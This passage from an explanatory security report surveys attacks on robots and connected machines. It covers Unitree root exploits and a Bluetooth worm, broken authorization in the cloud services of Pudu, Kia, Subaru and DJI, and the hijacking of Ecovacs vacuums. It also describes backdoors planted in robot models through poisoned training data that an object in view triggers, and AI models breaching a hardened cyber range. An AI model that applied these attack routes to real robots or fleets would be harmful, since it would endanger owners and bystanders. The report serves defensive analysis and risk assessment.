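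heise online's *39C3*, a report on the talk, describes a recorded demonstration in which the G1 threw hard punches at a dummy when it heard a codeword. To achieve this, the team spent two weeks working out and altering the program that controls its movements. They also found that the handheld remote control used no encryption, so an attacker could steer someone else's robot without installing anything on it. Unitree told them that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware.

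### Two ways into the Go2

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) describes two flaws that Laflamme and a colleague found in the Go2 robot dog. The first was in the middleware, where the robot accepted DDS messages containing a small program and ran it as root without checking who had sent them. The second involved the phone app, which stores preprogrammed actions in a database on the phone. Laflamme altered the database so that the robot ran his code in place of one of those actions.

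In both attacks, he made the code persistent by tying it to a button on the robot's handheld controller. Anyone who later pressed the button would run the code again.

Both flaws affected versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9. Version 1.1.11 still had the app flaw, while the middleware flaw remained only in its EDU edition, which is for education and research. Unitree released version 1.1.13 on 24 February. Laflamme expects the middleware flaw to stay in the EDU edition because of how that edition has to work. He praised Unitree's security staff for answering promptly, a clear improvement on the UniPwn affair. In November 2025, the company had opened a formal channel for reporting flaws.

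Another flaw from the same week could help malware persist on a robot. Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but an attacker could obtain the key, alter an update and have the robot trust it. According to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in a database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the flaw appeared to affect every product the company sold. At the time, nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered update into the normal update process.

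### The worm on the G1 EDU

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1, and on 27 August 2026 he published two ways to get root on the G1 EDU's motor computer. Xakep gives the affected firmware as 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, on the first hardware version, and says Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. The official entries, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, cover firmware up to 1.5.2 with no starting version. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) says the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that the G1 and G1 EDU are separate models, and that nobody has confirmed the flaws on other Unitree robots.

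The first route requires access to the robot's local network. The robot's chat program accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it would save them. An attacker could therefore put a program in a folder that another service trusted, and that service would run it as root.

The second route starts over Bluetooth. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the robot's secret key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The service decrypted the key for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme made the robot join his Wi-Fi network. He then sent it more data than its Bluetooth program had room for, which overwrote nearby memory and gave him root access.

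He also turned the attack into a worm, so that a compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range on its own. He demonstrated this spread, but only between two robots in one room.

Unitree repaired the cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000. The service now checks who owns a robot before it releases the key, which stops the worm as he demonstrated it. An attacker therefore needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Xakep reports that Unitree has prepared firmware patches for most of the problems but has not said whether owners can get them, and The Hacker News could not identify any version that fixes either flaw.

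### How fast a worm could travel

Suppose a worm needs three minutes to infect a robot, roughly the time in the GeekCon report, and every infected robot immediately starts infecting another. The number of infected robots then doubles every three minutes. Starting from one robot, the worm would infect the whole delivery fleet of 10,000 within 14 doublings, or 42 minutes.

The worm would spread much more slowly than that among robots in several cities. If the company keeps them overnight in 200 depots of 50, the worm could fill one depot in six doublings, or 18 minutes. To spread to another depot, an infected robot would have to meet one of that depot's robots on the street. Two robots passing each other at walking pace stay within 30 metres for only about 20 seconds, which is too short for the worm to spread. But an attacker who controls the motors can make the infected robot turn round and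 follow the other one.

Software updates can stop the worm even before every robot is updated. If an infected robot would pass the worm to R others in an unprotected fleet, the outbreak dies out once more than 1 − 1/R of the robots have the update. In a closed depot, R could be as high as 49, and about 98% of the robots would need the update. The fix to Unitree's cloud service applied to every robot at once, without anyone installing anything.

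### Malicious model files and backdoored weights

A robot company can also install malware on its own machines by downloading a learned model. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and an attacker can add other instructions that run when someone opens the file. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. One of them opened a connection that would give a stranger control of the computer. Some of the files may have been tests by other researchers.

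This problem has a fairly good technical solution. The safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening a file doesn't run any code. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most common software for building such models, has also blocked model files from running arbitrary code by default. Companies that use older software may still be exposed.

A safe file format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model's weights. In MuTRAP, the backdoor responded to a nonsense word in a request. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants through poisoned training recordings and triggers with an object in the robot's view. In simulated tasks, the model carried out the attacker's goal 97% of the time when the object was present, and performed as well as before when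 it was absent.

A malicious file can give an attacker control of the whole computer, including the program that checks the robot's speed. Backdoored weights affect only the model's outputs, so a separate speed limit still works. They are harder to find, though, because they contain no suspicious code for a virus scanner to detect.

Backdoors also defeat the safety proof differently from other malware. Code that arrives after testing changes φ, and the company could detect it by comparing the robot's software with the tested version. If the backdoor was in the model before testing, the two versions match, and a digital signature would confirm that the robot is running the approved weights. The failure then comes from π, because the street contains an object that never appeared in the tests.

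### Injuries

There is no publicly documented case of malware injuring someone through a robot. Researchers carried out the attacks on Unitree's robots, the Universal Robots arm and RAVEN II as demonstrations. Triton was a real attack on a working plant, but the target was not a robot. However, ransomware that was not designed for robots has stopped factories full of them. In May 2017, the worldwide WannaCry outbreak interrupted production at Renault and Nissan.

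The security vendor Rescana has suggested that attackers are already using the G1 EDU flaws. The table of supposed signs of an attack in its *Critical active exploitation alert Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot vulnerabilities* includes Laflamme's own website, a security news site and Reddit, but visits to these would show only that someone had been reading about the flaws. According to CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth flaw is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

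The lack of known injuries is only moderately reassuring. Humanoids are still rare in public places, so attackers have had few chances to hurt anyone with them. An accident investigator might also have no reason to look for malware, especially if it had erased itself. At the Saudi plant, engineers investigated the first shutdown without finding the intruders, who stayed in the network for another two months.

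## Attacks through apps, websites and cloud services

An attacker who can send orders through a company's cloud service can control its delivery robots without breaking into them. The robots carry out those orders with the same software that passed the safety tests. In several of the best-documented cases, the intruder logged in with an ordinary account, and the service failed to check which machines that account was allowed to command.

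### How an order reaches the robot

When a customer logs in to the phone app, the service checks the password and returns a token, a long string that the app attaches to every later request in place of the password. If the customer taps "open the lid", the app sends the token, the action and the robot's serial number to an application programming interface (API), the interface through which the company's servers accept requests from other programs.

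The server usually can't contact the robot directly, because mobile networks and home routers tend to block connections from outside. Instead, the robot connects to a message broker in the cloud when it starts, and keeps the connection open. The broker is a program that passes messages between servers and robots. Many companies use a protocol called MQTT, which works much like the middleware inside the robot. Each robot subscribes to a topic that carries its orders, and publishes its position, battery level and camera images on other topics.

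Encryption stops a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network from reading or altering these messages. It does not protect against another customer of the same company, who has an encrypted connection to the same servers.

### A valid login for someone else's robot

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization establishes whether that person may do this particular thing to this particular machine.

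Suppose Alice orders lunch and the company sends robot 4127. When she asks to open the lid, the server should check that her token is genuine, and then that her account has a delivery waiting in that robot. If the programmer wrote only the first check, Alice still gets her lunch and nobody notices the missing one. But she could change 4127 to 4128 in the request and open the lid on somebody else's order. Security engineers call this flaw broken object-level authorization.

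If the serial numbers run from 1 to 10,000, a program sending 100 requests a second could reach the whole fleet in 100 seconds. Long random serial numbers would be much harder to guess, but they are a poor substitute for the missing check, because manufacturers print them on the case and other parts of the service may list them.

Ordinary testing misses this flaw because the system responds correctly to every legitimate request. Even a billion lunches delivered without an error would not reveal it. To find it, a tester has to log in as one customer and request another customer's robot, which takes two accounts and a few minutes.

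The fix is often a check that takes a single database lookup, but every function needs one. If a service has 200 functions and its programmers remember the check 99% of the time, the chance that all 200 have it is only 13%. It is safer to put the check in one place that every request must pass through. Unitree's cloud service lacked such a check when it released the secret keys of G1 EDU robots to anyone with a free account.

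### Robot waiters

The Chinese company Pudu Robotics makes BellaBot, which carries food in restaurants, and other robots for hospitals, hotels and offices. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker (2025) reports finding on 12 August that Pudu's servers checked whether a user had a valid token but not whether the user had permission. Anyone with a token could send somebody else's robot to a new destination or change its settings. One function accepted up to 20,000 shop numbers in a single request. According to Red Hot Cyber, an attacker could get a token by opening a trial account meant for potential buyers.

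Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking* says that Pudu operates over 100,000 robots in more than 1,000 cities. This figure is the size of the whole fleet, not the number of robots hijacked.

BobDaHacker first wrote that Pudu had ignored her until she contacted its largest customers, including a Japanese company with over 7,000 restaurants. She withdrew this accusation on 3 September after meeting with Pudu. The company had not received her first emails and began working on a fix as soon as it saw her report. It had repaired the flaw by 29 August, 17 days after she found it.

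### A tunnel into the Go1

CloudSail is a commercial service for reaching equipment behind a router. Unitree installed it on the Go1 robot dog and set it to start with the robot, but did not document it. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), anyone with a valid API key, which is a password for programs, could use CloudSail to take complete control of a Go1. The attacker could also reach other devices on the owner's network through the robot.

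Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later disclosed UniPwn, recovered such a key. CyberInsider reports that it let them list all connected robots and open a tunnel to them. This design was worse than Pudu's because the key belonged to no single owner and there was no ownership to check.

Accounts differ on what an attacker needed. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) says that anyone who came across a public web API could locate the robots and watch their cameras without logging in, and could control any robot whose owner had kept the default password. AHA! says that an attacker needed the key. Axios calls the flaw critical, while AHA! gives it a provisional severity of 6.1 out of 10, which looks too low if Axios is right about the cameras.

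Unitree had received a warning on Twitter in December 2023 about a suspected backdoor. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025, and Unitree cancelled the key two days later without announcing it. The CloudSail program stayed on the robots, so a new key would reopen the tunnel unless the owner had disabled the program. AHA! does not estimate how many robots were affected.

### Car dealers and support staff

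A service that checks ownership still relies on its record of who owns which machine. In June 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found they could change that record for Kia cars.

Kia dealers use a website to link a buyer's account to a new car. Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes how researchers signed up on this site the same way as an ordinary owner, and the server then gave them access to dealer functions. Starting from a licence plate, they could make themselves the car's main account holder in about 30 seconds. Kia's servers then accepted their commands as the owner's, and the real owner received no notification.

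Malwarebytes' *Millions of Kia vehicles were vulnerable to remote attacks* (2024) says the flaw affected any Kia built after 2013. But Curry's own table shows that none of the remote functions worked on some models, such as the 2021 Forte GT, and that on many cars from 2018 and 2019 an attacker could at most locate the car. Sixty-four days after the researchers reported the flaw, Kia told them it had fixed it and was testing the repair.

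In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes a similar problem that he and Shubham Shah found that November. Subaru's customer app was well protected, but its website for employees was not. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could reset that employee's password. The website then required a second proof of identity, but only the browser enforced this, so the researchers got past it by removing the request from the page.

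The employee account gave them access to nearly every internet-connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan, a total of millions of cars according to CyberInsider. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after Curry reported it.

That repair kept outsiders from taking over an employee's account, but it did not reduce employees' own access. Curry points out that a young employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because this is part of the job. A dishonest employee could misuse that access. A delivery company could reduce this risk by giving support staff control of one robot at a time, for 15 minutes, and only when a customer has asked for help.

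### Robot vacuums

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them using his own vacuum's token. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that this gave him access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries.

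DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI's message broker checked that a user's token was genuine but did not limit which topics the user could subscribe to. This let one user subscribe to every topic at once and collect over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI said correctly that the connections had always been encrypted, but encryption did not stop him from reading the messages as a logged-in user.

A social media post quoted by Popular Science gives a higher figure of over 10,000 robots. That figure may include DJI's portable battery stations, which used the same servers and also appeared in his results.

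Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit such flaws. This is plausible, but Azdoufal builds software for a living, so his case is weak evidence about beginners.

DJI says it had already found the problem itself in late January, and it released automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL reports that shortly after a spokesperson said the flaw was fixed, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data. The first fix had not reached all of DJI's servers.

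According to unwire.hk (2026), DJI paid Azdoufal $30,000 and in late February fixed another flaw, which let users watch a vacuum's video without its security code. In early March, DJI was still working on a more serious flaw that it had not made public. The Romo had certificates under two European security standards and from the testing company UL, so certification did not guarantee that the servers checked permissions properly.

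Real attackers had taken over another company's vacuums two years earlier. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes attacks on Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities within a few days. One vacuum chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while someone shouted abuse through its speaker, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Racial slurs came from another vacuum in El Paso until its owners unplugged it. It is unclear how many vacuums were hacked.

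TechYes' *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024) says that Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. If Ecovacs is right, authentication failed rather than authorization, because the attackers logged in as the owners.

The camera also required a four-digit PIN, so a stolen password alone should not have been enough to view its video. In December 2023, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown that an attacker could bypass the PIN because it was checked only by the app, not by the server. Subaru made the same mistake with its second proof of identity.

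### Watching a machine and moving it

An intruder who can read a machine's data can't necessarily make the machine move. With a message broker, for example, subscribing to a robot's camera topic and publishing to its order topic require separate permissions.

| Machine | What an intruder could see | What an intruder could make it do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pudu robots | Past calls and the robots at each shop | Go to a chosen place | Found by a researcher |
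| Unitree Go1 | Cameras and the owner's network | Anything, with the key | Demonstration |
| Kia cars | Owner's details, location and, on some models, camera images | Lock, unlock, start, stop, sound the horn | Demonstration on a rental car |
| Subaru cars | Owner's details and a year of locations | Lock, unlock, start, stop | Demonstration on a friend's car |
| DJI Romo | Camera, microphone and floor plans | Drive, according to press reports | Found by an owner |
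| Ecovacs X2 | Camera | Drive and play sound | Abuse in several cities |

The evidence that Azdoufal could drive other people's vacuums is weaker than the evidence that he could watch through them. DroneXL's technical explanation covers only reading messages, although TechRadar and the post quoted by Popular Science say he could also control the vacuums.

The attacks on Kia and Subaru could have led to physical harm even though they did not let anyone steer a car or release its brakes, because Subaru's records gave each car's location to within 5 metres. Curry had bought one of the cars for his mother, and from its 1,600 or so recorded positions a stalker could have learned where she lived and when she usually went out.

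Ecovacs is the only one of these cases with publicly reported abuse. Curry says nobody maliciously exploited the flaws at Kia or Subaru. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* calls the Ecovacs attacks an early indicator and considers a major incident involving embodied AI almost certain within ten years. Recorded Future sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast. But the forecast is more plausible because it counts long factory stoppages and industrial espionage as major incidents.

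### Robots on the open internet

Some robots accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, without requiring an account. This is usually tolerable on a closed laboratory network, but it becomes dangerous when somebody gives the robot a public internet address, perhaps to work on it from home.

An obscure internet address gives a robot little protection, because a program that tries a million addresses a second can get through all 4.3 billion or so in the older addressing system, IPv4, in 72 minutes. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Brown University scanned the internet for systems running ROS, which preceded ROS 2 and had no login. They found about 100 exposed systems, some of them working robots, and took control of a robot at the University of Washington with its owners' permission. The scans are old and found mainly research machines, so they are poor evidence of how common such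 exposure is today.

Manufacturers can make this mistake more likely. In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, an expert named Li says Unitree's robot dogs often shipped with remote login and low-level control switched on for developers' convenience. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before sale. Low-level control is especially risky because it generally lets a user command the joints directly, bypassing the program that plans a safe path. An owner who needs remote access can put the robot behind a private network that requires a login.

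### Driving from a distance

A delivery company may employ operators who take over remotely when a robot gets stuck, watching live video and sending steering commands many times a second. Home robots may use remote operators too. Popular Science notes that 1X already sells a humanoid that often does household chores with some human help.

An attacker can do harm just by slowing this link down. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres during a 0.2-second delay and 3 metres during a two-second delay. A remotely driven car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres in two seconds. Delays in the video and in the commands add up, so the car may already have reached a pedestrian by the time the operator brakes.

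Encryption doesn't prevent an attacker from delaying commands, because someone who controls a device on the route can hold a message back without being able to read it. The robot can check the age of each command and stop if it has received nothing fresh for, say, 0.3 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 45 centimetres before it started to brake. However, an attacker can then stop the robot at any time by interrupting the link.

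In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington tested such attacks on the surgical robot RAVEN II while volunteers used it remotely to move small blocks. Delayed and lost commands made the arms harder to control. The researchers could also take over the robot completely, or repeatedly trigger its emergency stop by sending commands for movements that were too fast.

An intruder could also hijack the link by logging in as an operator. If any operator's account can drive any robot, the company has the same problem Subaru had with employee accounts, but here the intruder could also steer. The server could let each operator drive only one robot, and only after that robot has sent a request for help.

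### A valid order from the wrong person

In the Pudu attack, the intruder did not need to change φ, the tested system. Each robot would still have run its normal program, so comparing its software with the tested version would have shown no difference. The intruder's orders are part of π, the environment, which engineers would have modelled on real customers' orders.

An intruder can cause harm by choosing among ordinary orders. Suppose the delivery robot has a failure risk of 10⁻⁴ per mission at one awkward junction and 10⁻⁷ everywhere else (both figures are invented). If one mission in 200 uses the junction, the average risk is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold of 10⁻⁶. If an intruder sends all 10,000 robots across the junction, the expected number of harms is 1, compared with 0.006 for 10,000 ordinary missions. Every robot works as certified, and a customer could have placed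 any one of the orders. The expected number might be even higher, because nobody tested what happens when thousands of robots arrive at the same junction.

The worst-case proof suggested for hostile pedestrians could deal with this if it covered every order the robot accepts. The bound would then hold whoever sent the order. This seems achievable if the robot accepts only destinations and refuses any route that is too dangerous. It is much harder if the cloud service can also set wheel speeds, raise the speed limit or switch off obstacle detection. The company can make the proof easier by having the robot reject such orders and enforce the limits itself. The proof still wouldn't cover spying or theft. For example, an intruder could have a customer's medicine delivered to the wrong house while the robot stayed within the safety bound.

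The company can also limit how many robots one account can command. If the limit for customers is three robots an hour, an intruder would need more than 3,300 accounts to redirect the whole fleet within an hour. The limit wouldn't stop someone who controlled the message broker, because the broker can send orders to every robot.

Recorded Future advises owners to plan how they would take their robots out of service and to work out what the downtime would cost. A delivery company would find it easiest to stop its 10,000 robots through the cloud service, but an intruder who controls that service could block or cancel the order. An emergency stop for the fleet would therefore need a separate connection to the robots, with its own keys.

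## How security is tested and assured

Security engineers list the attacks they can think of, judge how much harm each could do and how difficult it would be, and decide which ones to prevent. They rarely claim that a robot will suffer fewer than a certain number of successful attacks per million missions. For a few kinds of attack, a mathematical proof can show that every attempt will fail if the attacker stays within stated limits.

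### A threat analysis for the delivery robot

Carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) explains the standard's method using a headlamp as an example. The asset, meaning the thing to protect, is the internal wiring that carries the "lamp on" messages. One possible damage is that the headlamp goes out during a night drive, which an attacker could cause by forging a message. The paper rates this damage "major" for safety and "negligible" for privacy, on a scale that runs up to "severe".

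For the delivery robot, the asset could be the speed commands that reach the motor controller. A false command could make the robot speed up and hit a pedestrian, and the safety damage would be severe. An attacker could get such a command to the controller by several paths, and the company has to judge how feasible each one is.

The standard rates how feasible an attack is using five factors: the time it takes (including the time to find the flaw), the attacker's expertise, the inside knowledge required, the opportunity to reach the machine, and the equipment. One method in an annex scores each factor, giving more points for greater difficulty, and adds the scores. For time, an attack gets 0 points if it takes up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months, and 19 for anything longer. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low,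 and 25 or more very low. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check in the cloud service | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Device clipped to the motor wires | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Bluetooth flaw that nobody has found yet | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
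| The same Bluetooth flaw after publication | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Chosen bit flips in the learned model | 19 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 48 | Very low |

The company combines impact and feasibility into a risk value for each path, then chooses a treatment. It can reduce the risk from the cloud service by adding the missing check, or avoid it by not letting the cloud service set wheel speeds. It can share a risk with an insurer, and it would probably accept the risk of bit flips.

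These totals are less precise than they look. An attack that takes two months gets 13 more points than one that takes one month, but the same number as one that takes six. Two competent teams could easily disagree by enough points to change a rating. He and colleagues disliked this dependence on expert judgement in older risk assessments. The impact scale also suits fleets poorly because it ends at "severe", so an attack that kills one person can get the same safety rating as one that kills a hundred.

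### Scoring a single flaw

Companies also have to decide how urgently to repair each reported flaw. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

CVSS was designed for office computers, and its version 3.0 has no term for physical harm. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a plug-in device that connected a car's internal network to Wi-Fi and whose default password was "password". An attacker could use it to crash the car. CVSS 3.0 scores this flaw at 7.6, or 8.8 if the analyst counts effects beyond the device. A flaw that only lets a stranger read confidential data over the internet can score 7.5.

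Their alternative, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), adds a term H for physical harm. If the effects stay within the vulnerable component, the impact part of the score is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2H]

where C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. H is 0.35 if the flaw could hurt people, 0.15 if it could only damage the surroundings and 0 if it could do neither. Danger to people therefore adds 2.7 points, and danger to the surroundings 1.2. RVSS also raises the score of flaws that have gone unrepaired for years, and treats a robot in an airport as easier to reach than one in a locked factory.

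| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Small educational robots accept commands without a login | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Telepresence robot runs commands sent from a nearby network | 8.8 | 10 |
| Industrial arm has a memory error in a network service | 10 | 10 |
| ROS 2 middleware test program never quits | 0 | 5.9 |

The lower score for the educational robots makes sense because they are too small to do much damage. The telepresence robot's score is less convincing. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say it presents little danger to anyone, yet it scores the same as an industrial arm because the scale stops at 10. The designers chose the values for H themselves and did not derive them from injury data.

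RVSS has not replaced CVSS. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes a public database of robot flaws that uses RVSS, but Alias Robotics led the work on both. Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, lets analysts record a danger to people, though only in optional fields.

### What a penetration test shows

In a penetration test, a company hires experts to attack its product within agreed limits. If they get in, they have shown that a flaw exists, and they can usually explain how to fix it.

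A security test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. Suppose 80% of robots of a certain type have a serious flaw, and a two-week test finds such a flaw half the time when there is one. A clean test lowers the probability that a robot of this type has a serious flaw only from 80% to 67%. Four independent clean tests would lower it to 20%, but testers with similar training tend to try similar things, so four teams could all miss the same flaw.

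More hours of security testing do not provide cumulative statistical evidence the way more missions without a failure do, because two weeks of work by hired experts is not a random sample of what attackers will try. Criminals can spend a year on an attack, bribe an employee or break into a supplier, all of which the testers' contract probably forbids.

### Measuring effort instead of time

A robot that nobody attacks can go for years without a security breach, so its clean record shows very little about how well it would resist one. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, therefore proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, working hours and skill. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of a system is the function

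R(e) = P(E > e)

which gives the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. To get from this to a breach rate per year, the company would also have to know how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues leave that second question aside, because it depends on the outside world more than on the system.

The simplest assumption is that every hour of attack has the same chance of success. If a breach takes 1,000 hours on average, the system withstands a 40-hour attack 96% of the time, since e^(−40/1000) is 0.96. A hundred such attacks total 4,000 hours, and the system would withstand all of them only 2% of the time. This calculation treats a hundred people who each try for a week as equivalent to one person who works for two years, which Littlewood and colleagues doubt. If all hundred people try the same well-known tricks, the system could withstand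 all their attacks nearly 96% of the time.

The chance of success probably changes during a single attack as well. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn from their failures and invent new attacks. Littlewood and colleagues did not know which effect was stronger, and suggested experiments with "tame" attackers. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two such experiments, which looked at how to measure effort and reward.

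The five factors of ISO/SAE 21434 are a rough version of the same idea, with points instead of a measured distribution.

### AI makes attacks cheaper

Any measure of effort goes out of date when attackers get better tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year, and two later models that were well above that trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

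AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a security company helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

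A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. The test also targeted a network of Windows computers, not a robot.

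Even so, it is a good example of why a review that finds no flaws is weak evidence of security. The network had a way in that the experts who built and checked it did not know about.

AI attackers also make it easier to measure the effort a breach takes, as Littlewood and colleagues wanted. A human tester who has broken into a system once cannot forget how, but AISI can start the same model afresh 12 times and record the effort each time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time. This result applies only to that model in that setup, so a new model would need new runs.

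Attackers may soon get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and alter. It found the open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models also cost less, at $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for one of the closed models.

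In the threat analysis, the undiscovered Bluetooth flaw got 24 points, 17 of them for the months needed to find it. If an AI model cut the search to three weeks, the total would fall to 11 and the attack's feasibility rating would go from low to high, even though the robot had not changed. AI is much less help to an attacker who has to open the case and clip a device to the wires. Ratings for attacks through networks and apps will therefore probably go out of date faster than ratings for attacks on hardware.

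### A proven kernel

Some guarantees hold no matter how skilled the attacker is. The best-known example concerns the kernel, the part of an operating system that decides which programs can use which memory and devices. A flaw in the kernel can give an intruder control of the whole computer, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

seL4 is a kernel of only about 10,000 lines. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification says. The proof covers every possible input, including hostile ones, and rules out memory overflows inside the kernel, for example. Later proofs showed that a program on seL4 cannot change memory unless the system's designers gave it permission.

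The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer and voltage glitches break this assumption. The proof also assumes that the designers gave each program the right permissions. It does not rule out leaks through timing.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried out seL4 in a programme called HACMS. Engineers put it on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and kept the less trusted software in separate compartments. In 2015, a team of professional attackers was given access to one of those compartments and six weeks to break out. They could not reach the flight controls. The proof gives a reason to expect the same result from other attackers, which a successful penetration test alone would not.

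On the delivery robot, the seL4 kernel could stop an intruder in the Bluetooth program from reaching the program that limits the robot's speed. It would not protect against a misleading poster. If the learned model chooses a dangerous speed, the kernel will deliver that command unchanged.

### Working out the truth from false readings

Another kind of proof deals with false sensor readings. Suppose an attacker controls q of a robot's sensors, but the robot does not know which. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014), by Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi, shows that a computer can still work out the robot's true state, such as its position and speed, if the system would remain observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. A system is observable when its sensors are enough to determine its state.

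The number is 2q because, if two states could both explain the readings, each explanation would treat at most q sensors as false. At least p − 2q sensors would then be consistent with both states, and if those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Recovering the state therefore requires that the attacker control fewer than half the sensors, because otherwise no sensors would be left over. For example, if two of five speedometers are false, the three that agree on the true speed are still a majority.

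A majority of uncompromised sensors is not always enough. Suppose the delivery robot gets its position from satellites, from matching LiDAR points to a map, and from counting wheel turns, and an attacker controls one of the three. Without the satellite receiver and the LiDAR, only the wheel counter is left, and it measures how far the robot has moved but not where it started. The condition fails, so the robot may be unable to tell which of the other two is giving false readings. A trusted starting point would help until errors in the wheel counts built up.

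The basic theorem also assumes an accurate linear model of how the machine moves and no ordinary measurement noise. With noise, such methods can at best limit the error. The assumption about q is harder to justify because it has to come from a threat analysis. One laser might blind two LiDARs of the same type, and an intruder in the middleware could alter the readings of every sensor at once.

### Randomized smoothing

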